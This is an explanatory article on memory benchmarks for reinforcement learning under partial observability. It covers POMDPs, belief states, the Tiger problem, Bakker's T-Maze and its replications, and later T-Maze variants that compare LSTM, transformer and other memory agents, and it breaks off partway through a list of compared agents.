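# Memory benchmarks for reinforcement learning under partial observability: T-Maze, RockSample, Battleship and pixel-based tasks

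## What is partial observability, and why does it call for memory?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A task is partially observable when the agent's current observation leaves out information it needs to act well. For example, a card player cannot see the other players' hands, and a robot in a building with identical corridors cannot tell from its current view which corridor it is in. Earlier observations often contain the missing information, so an agent that remembers them can do better than one that does not. Researchers measure this ability with small artificial tasks, of which the T-Maze, RockSample and Battleship are the best known, and more recently also with tasks whose observations are images. They model these tasks mathematically as partially observable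 Markov decision processes, or POMDPs.

### From full to partial observability

In the simpler Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the full state of its world at each step, picks an action and collects a reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Because of this Markov property, an agent that sees the state does not need memory, since the past would not improve its predictions.

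The agent aims for a high return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards it collects. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting can also be read as a risk of interruption, because the sum equals the expected total reward, without discounting, if the episode had a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step.

A POMDP keeps all of this and adds a set of observations Ω and an observation function O. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′. The state still determines the rewards, but the agent no longer sees it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The state is the robot's true position, and its actions are moves and turns. The robot sometimes overshoots or stays where it is, and T gives the probability of each outcome. Its sensors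 cover only the immediate surroundings and occasionally mistake a corridor for a corner, and O gives the probability of each reading. Even with perfect sensors, identical hallways on the fourth and seventh floors would give the same observation.

The robot does have its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. If it remembers taking the elevator up from the fourth floor, it can tell the two hallways apart.

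### What look-alike states cost

A memoryless agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it must behave the same way in all states that look the same. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how bad this can get with an example that has two actions and two states, both of which produce the same observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R is different in each state.

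With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state collects 1 at every step, for a return of 10. A memoryless agent that always picks the same action at best collects 1 on the first step, moves to the other state and then loses 1 at every later step, for a return of −8. Tossing a coin at every step raises the expected return to 0. An agent that alternates between the two actions gets at least 8, because it can pick the wrong action only on the first step. To alternate, it has to remember one bit, its last action. Since all these returns scale with R, confusing just two states can lower an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount.

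Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) noted in *Learning Policies with External Memory* that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable domains, although finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The benefit of memory therefore depends on the task and on how much of its state is hidden. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on simulated drug dosing. The two kinds of agent performed similarly when they saw the simulated patient's full state, but the agents with memory performed much better when they saw only incomplete and noisy measurements.

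### Belief states and the Tiger problem

A history grows with every step, which makes it an awkward thing to base decisions on. If the agent knows T and O, it can replace the history with a belief state b, which assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the world is in it. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

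The sum gives the probability of each next state before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then shifts belief toward the states that make the observation likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

The usual illustration is the Tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman adapted from an older puzzle in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It can open either door or listen, and listening correctly indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the correct door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for each time it listens. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger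 behind a randomly chosen door.

At first b(left) = b(right) = 0.5. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The numerator for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and for "right" it is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by their sum, 0.5, gives b(left) = 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, even though the tiger is probably on the left. A belief state therefore has to hold probabilities, not just the best guess. A second growl from the left gives left and right weights of 0.7225 and 0.0225, so b(left) ≈ 0.97, and the expected reward of opening that door rises to about +6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to keep listening until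 one side leads by two growls. If listening accuracy is 0.65 instead of 0.85, the lead has to be five, so worse observations call for more memory.

A memoryless agent does badly here because it can use only the latest growl. It can never be more than 85% sure where the tiger is, and at 85% opening a door has a negative expected reward. Its best policy is to listen forever, for a reward of −1 per step.

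In the Tiger problem, the hidden state stays the same while the agent listens. The sum in the formula matters when the state can change. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent sees only whether it is on the goal, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It starts on one of the other three squares with equal probability, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief changes from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, it is about 74% sure of being on the fourth square, even though both observations were the same.

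A belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, so once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would help it choose an action. It need not be the most compact such statistic. In the Tiger problem, a running count of left growls minus right growls works just as well.

### Planning with a model, learning without one

There are two ways to put this into practice. A planner computes its actions from the functions T, O and R, or at least a simulator of them. Since the belief state is sufficient, the planner can treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary MDP and look for the best action in each. It therefore needs no special rule for gathering information. It listens when the reward it expects to gain from a better-informed choice exceeds the reward it loses by listening.

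POMDPs are hard to solve exactly because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of steps. A plan must specify what to do after every possible observation. The Tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and over 14 million four-step plans. Planners can discard most of these early (only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for at least one belief), but in the worst case too many remain. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) cites proofs that exact solution is PSPACE-complete over a fixed number of steps, a class thought to be harder than NP, and undecidable over an unlimited number. Practical planners therefore approximate. Some compute a policy for all situations in advance, which can take hours. Others search ahead from only the current belief at each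 step during the task.

A learning agent lacks the model. In the setting described in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024), it does not even know which states exist, so it cannot assign probabilities to them. It has to learn its own summary of the past from experience. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls the rule that produces this summary a memory function. In its recurrent form, it computes a new memory state from the old one and the latest observation and action, mₜ = μ(oₜ, aₜ, mₜ₋₁), just as the belief update computes a new belief from the old one. Unlike the belief update, μ starts with no information about the task, and the agent can tell only from rewards whether μ is keeping the right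 information.

In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved that when the hidden state changes deterministically, a network with a linear memory update can reproduce the logarithm of the belief state exactly, up to the normalizing constant. In the listening phase of the Tiger problem, for example, each growl multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85/0.15, so the agent only has to add or subtract about 1.73 from the log odds. When transitions are random, the exact update is no longer linear and the result does not hold in general. For nearly deterministic transitions, though, Zhao and colleagues give a linear memory that identifies the true state with an error rate close to the best possible. These results prove only that a suitable memory exists, and benchmarks can help determine whether training finds it.

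### Recurrent networks, transformers and PPO

A recurrent network carries information forward in a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at every step. The two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), control the update with gates. A GRU computes a candidate h̃ₜ from the new observation and the old hidden state, and mixes the two states: hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ. The gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the observation, so the network can learn to store a signal when it appears and keep it afterwards. Even if zₜ stays at 0.01, only about 37% of the original content remains after 100 steps. The hidden state's fixed length is also a limit, which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes as a bottleneck on the flow of information.

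A transformer takes in a window of past inputs together instead of keeping a running summary. For the current decision, it computes how relevant each input is and averages their contents using these relevance scores as weights, a step known as attention. If the window is long enough, the transformer can access an observation from 80 steps back as easily as the last one. A plain transformer cannot access anything from before the window, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the window's length. Zhao and colleagues cite this computation and the lack of recurrence as reasons why transformers have had a more modest effect on reinforcement learning than on other kinds of sequence modeling.

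Most of the recent comparisons train both kinds of network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In each round, the agent first acts with its current policy, usually in many copies of the task at once. A second part of the network, the critic, estimates the return to expect at each step. The action's advantage A is how much better the outcome was than this estimate. PPO then changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep a single round from changing the policy too much, it maximizes the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase this objective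 further.

That formula has no term for memory, so the memory function improves only because the training signal passes back through the network to the steps where it stored or dropped information. An agent can therefore fail a memory task either because its network can't hold the information for long enough or because training never connects a late reward with the early observation that mattered (a failure of credit assignment).

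*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) showed that a recurrent agent with carefully chosen architecture and settings could beat methods designed for particular kinds of POMDP, doing so on 18 of 21 environments. Recurrent agents had previously had a poor reputation compared with these specialized methods, and the paper showed that much of the problem was how they had been implemented.

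The recurrent part of an agent's network may not need training at all. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze a GRU at its random initial weights and trained only the layers around it, which held 597,253 of the 1,385,221 parameters in the PPO version. The frozen networks supported recall over hundreds of steps, and the agents matched fully trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. A random network's hidden state evidently retains enough of the history for a trained output layer to extract the relevant information. However, Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study, with a different learning algorithm, in which frozen networks failed on three tasks that involved counting or accumulating. Still, a high score on a memory task does not by itself show that the agent learned what to store.

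### Two lines of benchmarks

The tasks in this field have two separate origins, one of which is research on planning. POMDPs came from operations research, and when Cassandra and colleagues brought them to artificial intelligence in the 1990s, the largest problem they tried had 23 states. A decade later, the limit was still about a few hundred states. Smith and Simmons (2004), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, built RockSample as a harder test for their new planner. In RockSample, a rover with a noisy sensor decides which rocks to collect, and their largest version had 12,545 states. In 2010, Silver and Veness turned the board game Battleship, in which the opponent's fleet is hidden, into a test for a planner meant for still larger problems.

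The T-Maze comes from work on agents that learn without a model to plan with. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used it to show that an agent with an LSTM could remember an early signal down a long corridor until it reached the junction where it needed the signal. The task was hard because of this delay, whereas RockSample was hard because of its number of states.

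Reinforcement learning researchers drew on both lines of work in the mid-2020s. In 2024, Allen and colleagues used the T-Maze to explain their method, then tested a recurrent agent on large POMDP benchmarks. In 2025, Tao and colleagues combined the T-Maze, RockSample and Battleship in one suite, POBAX, with mazes, simulated robots and image-based tasks. They left out the Tiger problem and most other classic planning examples, which they considered too small to be difficult for a modern neural network.

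## What does the original T-Maze test?

The T-Maze tests whether an agent can remember one piece of information until it becomes useful. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign visible only from the starting square shows whether the goal is north or south of the junction at the other end. Bakker wanted the delay between seeing the sign and using it to be the task's only real difficulty.

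### The rules

The maze is a grid, and the agent can move north, east, south or west. It observes three bits at each step. At the start they are 011 or 110, depending on where the goal is. They are 101 throughout the corridor and 010 at the junction. Turning toward the goal at the junction earns a reward of 4, and turning the other way earns −0.1. Either turn ends the episode, and the next one begins with the goal on a randomly chosen side. The agent also receives −0.1 whenever it stands still, for example after walking into a wall. Bakker varied the corridor length N from 5 to 70.

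Only the direction of the final turn requires memory. The corridor and the junction look different, so the agent can learn without memory to go east in the corridor (101) and turn at the junction (010). In *Solving POMDP with Reinforcement Learning and Extended Long Short-Term Memory*, a master's thesis that reexamined the experiment, Nielsen (2006) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning solves the maze quickly if the goal is always on the same side, and that it also works well if the sign stands at the junction.

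The sign carries one bit of information. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured what agents remembered in a version with R possible signs, where they learned by imitating an expert. In theory, an agent has to carry log₂ R bits down the corridor, or 1 bit for two signs and 2 bits for four. The agents that met the paper's criteria for success, which included remembering the sign at every corridor step, carried at least that much down the corridor and nothing after the junction. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the classic T-Maze, unlike some later versions, never requires an agent to replace a stored sign with a new one.

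### Why the delay is hard to bridge

The simplest form of memory is a window that shows the agent its last few observations. At the junction the sign is N steps old, so the window must hold N + 1 observations to include it. With a shorter window, the agent sees the same row of 101s followed by 010 whichever sign it started from, so it can only guess. *Decision Titan* (2026), for example, trained a decision transformer with a 5-step window on a T-Maze where the agent needed the sign after 6 steps. The transformer failed, but a version with the same window and an added long-term memory solved the task.

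A window that grows during training has a related problem. Bakker mentions a method by McCallum that starts with no history and extends its window one step at a time. In the T-Maze, the first N − 1 extensions add only more corridor, which does not help the agent choose a turn. The extensions therefore give no evidence that a longer window would help until the window reaches the sign.

In the T-Maze, unlike in many memory tasks, an agent cannot start by learning to bridge short delays, because each of Bakker's agents trained on a corridor of one length and the sign was never less than N steps old at the junction. The delay is even longer early in training, when the agent has not yet learned to walk straight. If it picks every move at random, half of its moves in the corridor run into a wall, and the rest take it forward or back with equal probability. It sees the sign again whenever it returns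 to the start, but from its last visit there it still needs 1 + 2(N² − 1)/3 steps on average to reach the junction. That is 67 steps for N = 10 and about 3,270 for N = 70. These histories also vary greatly between episodes. The agent therefore has to learn to walk down the corridor before it gets the short, regular histories that make the sign's role easy to find.

Training on short corridors can help if the experimenter provides them and the network's memory does not fade. De Geeter (2021), in *Using multistability to solve fading memory problems in reinforcement learning*, used recurrent units that can stay in any of several stable states. After training only on short T-Mazes, the agent also acted correctly in longer ones.

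### Bakker's experiment

Bakker compared three kinds of memory. The first was an LSTM with 3 memory cells and 12 ordinary hidden units. The second was an Elman network, a simple recurrent network without gates that feeds its 16 hidden units back in as input at the next step. The third was a table of values with a single memory bit, which the agent could switch on or off and then see as part of its observation. The task requires only one bit of memory, so all three could in principle solve a corridor of any length.

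The rest of the agent was the same in all three cases. It learned by Advantage(λ) learning, a variant of the better-known Q-learning. Both methods estimate how good each action a is in a state s, and both use the value V(s) of the best available action. Q-learning moves its estimate toward r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Advantage learning moves it toward

V(s) + (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) / κ

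With κ = 1, Advantage learning is identical to Q-learning. A smaller κ widens the gap between the best action and the others, which matters in a long corridor because a single wasted step reduces the return only slightly. For example, with γ = 0.98, as in Bakker's experiment, suppose a corridor square has a value of 3 and the square behind it has a value of 2.94. Q-learning gives stepping back a value of 2.88, while Advantage learning with Bakker's κ of 0.1 gives it about 1.81. The λ in the name refers to eligibility traces, which let an unexpected reward also adjust the estimates for earlier actions. With Bakker's λ of 0.8, this influence shrinks to about 9% after ten steps, so traces alone could not connect the junction to a distant sign.

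The agent also needed to explore at the junction without constantly losing its way in the corridor. Bakker trained a second network to predict, from the current observation, the size of current and future errors in the agent's value estimates. The agent acted more randomly where the predicted errors were large. This directed exploration made it try both turns at the junction while walking fairly straight through the corridor.

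Bakker trained each kind of agent ten times at each corridor length. A run counted as a success if the agent learned to turn correctly more than 80% of the time while still exploring. In practice, such an agent turned correctly every time once it always took the action with the highest estimated value. The LSTM succeeded in all ten runs at every length up to 50, and its success rate fell gradually in longer corridors. The Elman network and the memory bit succeeded only in much shorter corridors, and even there they learned more slowly.

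The table with a memory bit did worst, even though the task requires exactly one bit of memory. Bakker attributes this to the table having no gradient with respect to past events. A recurrent network can calculate how a change in what it stored at the start would have altered its error at the junction. With the table, the agent has to learn by trial and error that setting the bit at the start helps many steps later.

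In a second experiment, Bakker made the corridor noisy by changing its observation from 101 to a0b, where a and b were random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn at each step. The two signs, 011 and 110, differ only in their first and last inputs, so the noise affected the same inputs that distinguish the signs. The middle input still identified the corridor. To handle the continuous values, Bakker divided each of the table's inputs into three equal ranges, so a corridor square could produce nine entries instead of one. The noise hurt the table's performance most and hardly affected the two recurrent networks. The LSTM again managed much longer corridors than the Elman network.

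### The vanishing gradient

The Elman network had enough room for the sign, but it could not learn to keep it over long corridors. To learn this, the network must work out how its error at the junction depends on its hidden state at the start. By the chain rule, this dependence is a product with one factor for each step in between:

∂h_N/∂h₀ = ∂h_N/∂h_(N−1) · … · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂h₀

For a single unit that feeds back into itself, each factor is the weight of the feedback connection times the slope of the unit's activation function. The slope of the common logistic function is at most 0.25. With a weight of 1, the product is below one millionth after ten steps, so the sign has practically no influence on learning. A larger weight can bring the factors closer to 1, but even small deviations from 1 compound over many steps. Factors of 0.9 give a product of about 0.005 after 50 steps, while factors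 of 1.1 give about 117, so the gradient explodes instead of vanishing.

An LSTM avoids this with a memory cell that adds new content to its old content. As long as nothing erases the cell, each factor along this path is 1, so their product is also 1, however long the corridor is. Gates control when the cell takes in new content and when the rest of the network can read it. According to Nielsen's summary, Bakker later found that one of a trained agent's three cells stored one sign, a second stored the other, and the third was of no use. The first cell's input gate opened at the start and then closed, and its output gate opened only at the junction.

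The LSTM reduces the problem but does not remove every difficulty of long corridors. *Memo* (2025), a paper on agents that summarize their past, describes a T-Maze with a corridor of up to 10,000 steps. It predicts that purely recurrent models will struggle there because training has to pass gradients back through every segment of the episode.

### Nielsen's replication

Nielsen repeated the corridor experiment with Bakker's settings and up to 100 runs per length, and had Bakker's code for comparison. Nielsen used a stricter criterion for success, 950 correct episodes out of 1,000, and usually capped runs at 5,000 episodes times the corridor length. Of Nielsen's runs, 79% succeeded at length 5 and only 39% at length 10, whereas all ten of Bakker's runs had succeeded at both lengths. The stricter criterion and the time limit may account for part of the gap, but Nielsen observed that agents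 that did not solve the maze fairly quickly never solved it.

Nielsen stopped the main test at length 57, after five lengths in a row without a success in ten runs. A separate test of 100 runs at length 70 produced one success, after 117,000 episodes. This confirms that Bakker's agent can solve a maze of that length, though it rarely does.

Nielsen then changed two settings of the learning algorithm, lowering κ from 0.1 to 0.01 and λ from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent now solved corridors of up to 144 steps, succeeding in two of ten runs at that length. Nielsen stopped there only for lack of time. The median training time hardly increased with corridor length. Since the memory was unchanged, the earlier limit must have come from how the agent learned. Bakker's κ of 0.1 was near the edge of the range that worked. At length 5, the success rate dropped sharply as κ approached 0.2, and plain Q-learning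 was among the worst choices. Eligibility traces, which are meant to speed up learning, made it slower and less reliable.

Nielsen also tested whether the agent could remember more than one bit, using a maze with seven possible goals, which requires log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. The agent reached about 700 correct episodes in 1,000, far above the 143 expected from guessing, but it never reached 950.

### The best return and the guesser's return

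The version in POBAX differs slightly from the original. Tao and colleagues use four bits for the observation: two for the sign and one each for the corridor and the junction. The rewards at the junction are still 4 and −0.1, but Tao and colleagues list no penalty for standing still. Their standard corridor length n is 10, and they give the best possible return as 4γ^(n+1).

The exponent is the number of moves the agent makes before it turns. In the T-Maze of Allen and colleagues, the agent starts one square before a corridor of length 5, so it reaches the junction after six moves and turns on its seventh action. The reward for the first action is not discounted, so the reward for the seventh is multiplied by γ⁶. In a corridor of length n, the agent reaches the junction after n + 1 moves, and the return for a correct turn is 4γ^(n+1). Bakker instead counts the steps from the sign to the junction,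 so a POBAX corridor of length 10 has the same delay as Bakker's with N = 11.

A memoryless agent must turn north with the same probability p whichever sign it saw. If the goal is to the north, the expected reward for the turn is 4p − 0.1(1 − p). If the goal is to the south, it is 4(1 − p) − 0.1p. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95. Since p cancels out, always turning north is as good as tossing a coin. If the agent walks straight to the junction, its expected return is 1.95γ^(n+1), or 48.75% of the best return.

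Without a penalty for standing still, a memoryless agent can do very slightly better. It can stay at the start when the sign points south and otherwise go to the junction and turn north. This avoids the −0.1 for a wrong turn and raises its expected return to 2γ^(n+1), exactly half of the best. In Bakker's version this strategy does not help, because each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1. In either version, an agent whose expected return is more than half of the best must be using its history.

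How large these returns are depends heavily on the discount factor. Allen and colleagues use γ = 0.9 and Bakker uses 0.98:

| Corridor length n | Best return, γ = 0.9 | Guessing, γ = 0.9 | Best return, γ = 0.98 | Guessing, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.13 | 1.04 | 3.54 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.61 | 3.20 | 1.56 |
| 70 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The discounted return also combines two skills, choosing the correct turn and reaching the junction quickly. With n = 10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always turns correctly but wastes seven steps on the way has a return of 0.60, slightly less than the 0.61 of an agent that walks straight to the junction and guesses. A return at or below the guessing level does not prove that an agent has forgotten the sign. The two agents do differ on Bakker's measure, the share of correct turns.

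### What a failure can mean

Tao and colleagues recommend the T-Maze as a sanity check for memory algorithms because its best return is known. Anyone can calculate that return in advance and check whether an agent has reached it, whereas on most benchmarks a score that stops improving could be the best possible one or a sign that something has gone wrong. The T-Maze is also small, and they train on it for only a million steps.

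Passing the check is a modest achievement. The transformer in POBAX, for example, keeps its internal states from the previous 128 steps by default, so a corridor of length 10 fits well inside its memory. A failure is more informative because it shows that some part of the agent or its training does not work, though not necessarily the memory.

Exploration is one possible cause of failure. When Nielsen kept the same LSTM but replaced directed exploration with the usual method of taking a random action 5% of the time, the success rate fell from 79% to 8% at length 5 and from 39% to 5% at length 10. Someone who saw only the 8% might have concluded that the LSTM could not remember a sign for five steps.

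The rewards can have a similar effect. At the start of a corridor of length 70 with γ = 0.9, wasting a step lowers the best possible return by about 0.0002, which is easily lost in the noise of the agent's estimates. With γ = 0.98, the loss is about 0.02. An agent that never learns to walk to the junction can't show what it remembers. Penalties for wasted moves make walking there easier to learn. According to the documentation of AMAGO, a reinforcement learning library, agents need much less experience to learn a T-Maze variant that differs from the library's standard version in its movement penalty.

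The way an agent estimates values can also hide the importance of the sign. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that always turns north. If it averages the rewards of complete episodes, ignoring discounting, it gives the north sign a value of 4. If it estimates the value of each observation from the value of the next one, it gives both signs a value of 1.95, because the corridor and the junction look the same after either sign. A recurrent network can correct this once it remembers the sign, but it probably makes the same mistake early in training. PPO has a setting that mixes the two kinds of estimate. Tao and colleagues tried six values of this setting, each with four learning rates, and chose one combination for each agent. The recurrent agent's chosen learning rate was ten times the transformer's.

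Finally, the program may contain a mistake. Nielsen found several in the thesis's code by comparing its behavior with that of Bakker's program, and believed ordinary testing would have missed them.

A full-state agent helps narrow down why a recurrent agent falls short of the best return, 4γ^(n+1). In the POBAX version, the full-state agent sees the sign at every step, including at the junction, so it needs no memory. If it also falls short, the problem lies at least partly in exploration, the training settings or the code. If it reaches the best return and the recurrent agent does not, the likely cause is the recurrent agent's memory or credit assignment.

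## What do later versions of the T-Maze add?

Later versions of the T-Maze keep the corridor and the junction but change what the agent has to do with the sign. The agent may have to find the sign first, replace the sign it remembers with a newer one, or reverse the sign's meaning. An agent that does well on one version can fail on another.

### Fetching the sign

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked whether transformers help reinforcement learning agents because they remember better or because they are better at credit assignment. Bakker's maze cannot distinguish these explanations because it requires both abilities. The agent needs long-term memory to choose the correct turn at the junction. It also needs long-term credit assignment to learn to walk there efficiently, since a step back in the corridor carries no immediate penalty and its effect appears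 only at the junction.

In the passive T-Maze of Ni and colleagues, the agent starts at the sign, as in the original. The episode lasts T steps, just long enough to walk T − 1 steps to the junction and turn. At each step before the turn, the agent loses 1/(T − 1) if it is behind where it would be had it walked straight. Reaching the goal earns 1, and there is no discounting. A perfect agent therefore gets 1, an agent that walks straight and guesses gets 0.5 on average, and an agent that never leaves the start gets −1.

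In the active T-Maze, the agent starts one square to the right of the sign. To learn which way to turn, it has to step left and read the sign before heading for the junction. The first step carries no penalty in either direction, and an agent that skips the sign stays on schedule down the corridor. That agent is at a disadvantage only at the junction, where it has to guess.

The memory length of a task is the smallest number of recent steps that predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history does. Ni and colleagues proved that at least one optimal policy needs no more than this many steps. Sometimes it needs far fewer. For example, in Repeat First, a task from the 2023 benchmark suite POPGym, the agent has to keep repeating its first observation. The reward always depends on that observation, but the agent can copy its own last answer.

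The credit assignment length in a given situation is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has produced strictly more expected reward than any worse action. For the whole task, it is the longest such delay under an optimal policy. If there are several optimal policies, it is the smallest of their longest delays. The passive maze has a memory length of T and a credit assignment length of 1, because every wasted step is penalized immediately. In the active maze both lengths are T, since the benefit of stepping left comes only with the last reward. Neither length measures how many bits the agent has to store or how noisy its observations are.

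Ni and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train LSTM agents and transformer agents with GPT-2's architecture. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 10 million steps, and gave the agents access to the whole episode. On the passive maze, the transformer solved every length from 50 to 1,500. The LSTM began to fail at 250, where its return fell below 0.5. An agent that forgot the sign could still have earned 0.5 by walking straight and guessing, so forgetting cannot be the only cause of the failure.

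On the active maze, both agents failed at 250 steps. At around 100 steps, the transformer did better than the LSTM and a second layer helped it, but extra layers made no difference in longer corridors. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment, because the transformer had already remembered a sign for 1,500 steps and it still reached the junction. However, an agent can reach the junction without first visiting the sign, so too little exploration at the start could also be the cause.

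### Do longer corridors still separate agents?

Some agents now handle corridors far longer than 1,500 steps. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in a passive maze of length 16 and tested them in one of length one million. Their method, adaptive stacking, gives the agent a fixed number of memory slots. When a new observation arrives, the agent chooses which observation to discard, and it learns this choice from rewards like any other action. The maze requires only two slots, one for the sign and one for the current observation.

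PPO agents with two memory slots, trained for a million steps, turned correctly in every test episode of the million-step maze. This held whether the rest of the network was an LSTM, a transformer or a plain network without recurrence. Agents that kept the latest 16 observations had enough memory for the training maze but failed in the long one.

The test is less demanding than its length suggests. The agent does not have to learn to navigate, because Nangue Tasse and colleagues removed navigation from their passive maze. Once it has learned to keep the sign and discard corridor squares, it sees the same two observations at every step, so it faces the same choice at step 900,000 as at step 9. However, it must make that choice very reliably. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of discarding the sign at each step, it would lose the sign in about 63% of episodes.

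The T-Maze experiment in *Memo* also removed navigation, but its agents trained in the long, 2,000-step corridor itself. The paper's transformer divides the past into segments and writes a short summary at the end of each one. The main version lets the agent attend to all earlier summaries. A recurrent version lets it attend only to the latest, which must therefore contain everything the agent needs from earlier segments. The recurrent version needed ten times as much training to first reach a perfect average reward, and it never held that score for three checkpoints in a row. The main version did as well as a transformer with access to the whole episode. The recurrent version's difficulty fits the paper's prediction about purely recurrent models, since only the main version gives the training signal a direct path from the junction to the first summary. The experiment did not include an LSTM.

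In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, a GPT-2-style transformer and their own, much simpler memory on both the passive and the active maze, with lengths from 200 to 600 and 80,000 episodes of training. Their memory, also called MATE, turns each transition (the old state, the action, the reward and the new state) into a list of numbers and adds it to a running total. An early entry stays in the total in full, but its share shrinks as the agent adds others.

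A running total, like the count of growls in the Tiger problem, does not record the order of events. The order does not matter if the hidden fact stays the same for the whole episode, as the side of the goal does in a T-Maze. But if a second sign could overrule the first, the agent would need to know which came last, and it could not tell from their sum.

On the passive maze, MATE and the transformer reached the best return at every length, while the LSTM's return fell as the corridor grew. On the active maze, MATE again did well at every length, but the transformer scored lower than it had on the passive maze. The LSTM did about as well as MATE up to a length of 400, then declined at 600.

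Hwang and colleagues changed the task, so these results are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Their agents see their own coordinates, and the penalty depends on how fast they move toward the junction. In the active version, the starting square also shows a false sign, and the agent cannot move toward the junction on its first step. Each reported score is the better of two runs, so luck could have affected the scores considerably.

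The training settings also make it hard to rule out insufficient exploration as the cause when an agent fails in the active maze. After the first tenth of training, the agents pick a random move with probability 1/T at each step. With T = 600 and four possible moves, an agent that does not yet favor the detour will move left at the start in about one episode in 2,400, or roughly 30 times in the remaining 72,000 episodes. In about half of these, another random move then leaves it too little time to reach the goal. An agent that fails may therefore have had too few successful detours to learn from.

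Under these training budgets, corridor length alone still separates LSTMs from transformers on the passive maze. It does not separate the newer designs from one another, because a full transformer, a set of summaries, a running total and a memory slot all make the sign easy to retrieve. A high maximum length can also reflect either of two different achievements, learning in a long corridor or learning a rule in a short one that happens to work at any length.

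### A new sign in every corridor

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the Endless T-Maze in January 2026. It requires the agent to replace a stored sign with a new one. The agent passes through n corridors in a row, and a new sign at the start of each one cancels the last. The sign disappears after one step, and the agent then sees only how far along the corridor it is, as a number between 0 and 1. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for a correct turn at a junction, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for every other step. In the fixed setting, all corridors have the same length l. In the random setting, their lengths vary uniformly up to l.

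The memory length is short because l is at most 10. An agent that kept its last 11 observations would always have the current sign among them and would never need to erase anything. The task is harder for agents that compress the past into a single state, because they have to erase the old sign or at least keep it from interfering with the new one.

An episode counts as a success only if the agent completes all n corridors. Guessing succeeds with probability 0.5ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three corridors and 0.1% for ten. An agent that remembered the first sign forever would succeed whenever all the signs agreed, which is 25% of the time for three corridors.

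The paper compared five agents, all trained with PPO for two million steps:

- PPO-LSTM is a recurrent agent.
- GTrXL is a transformer with added gates that stores its internal states from the last 100 steps.
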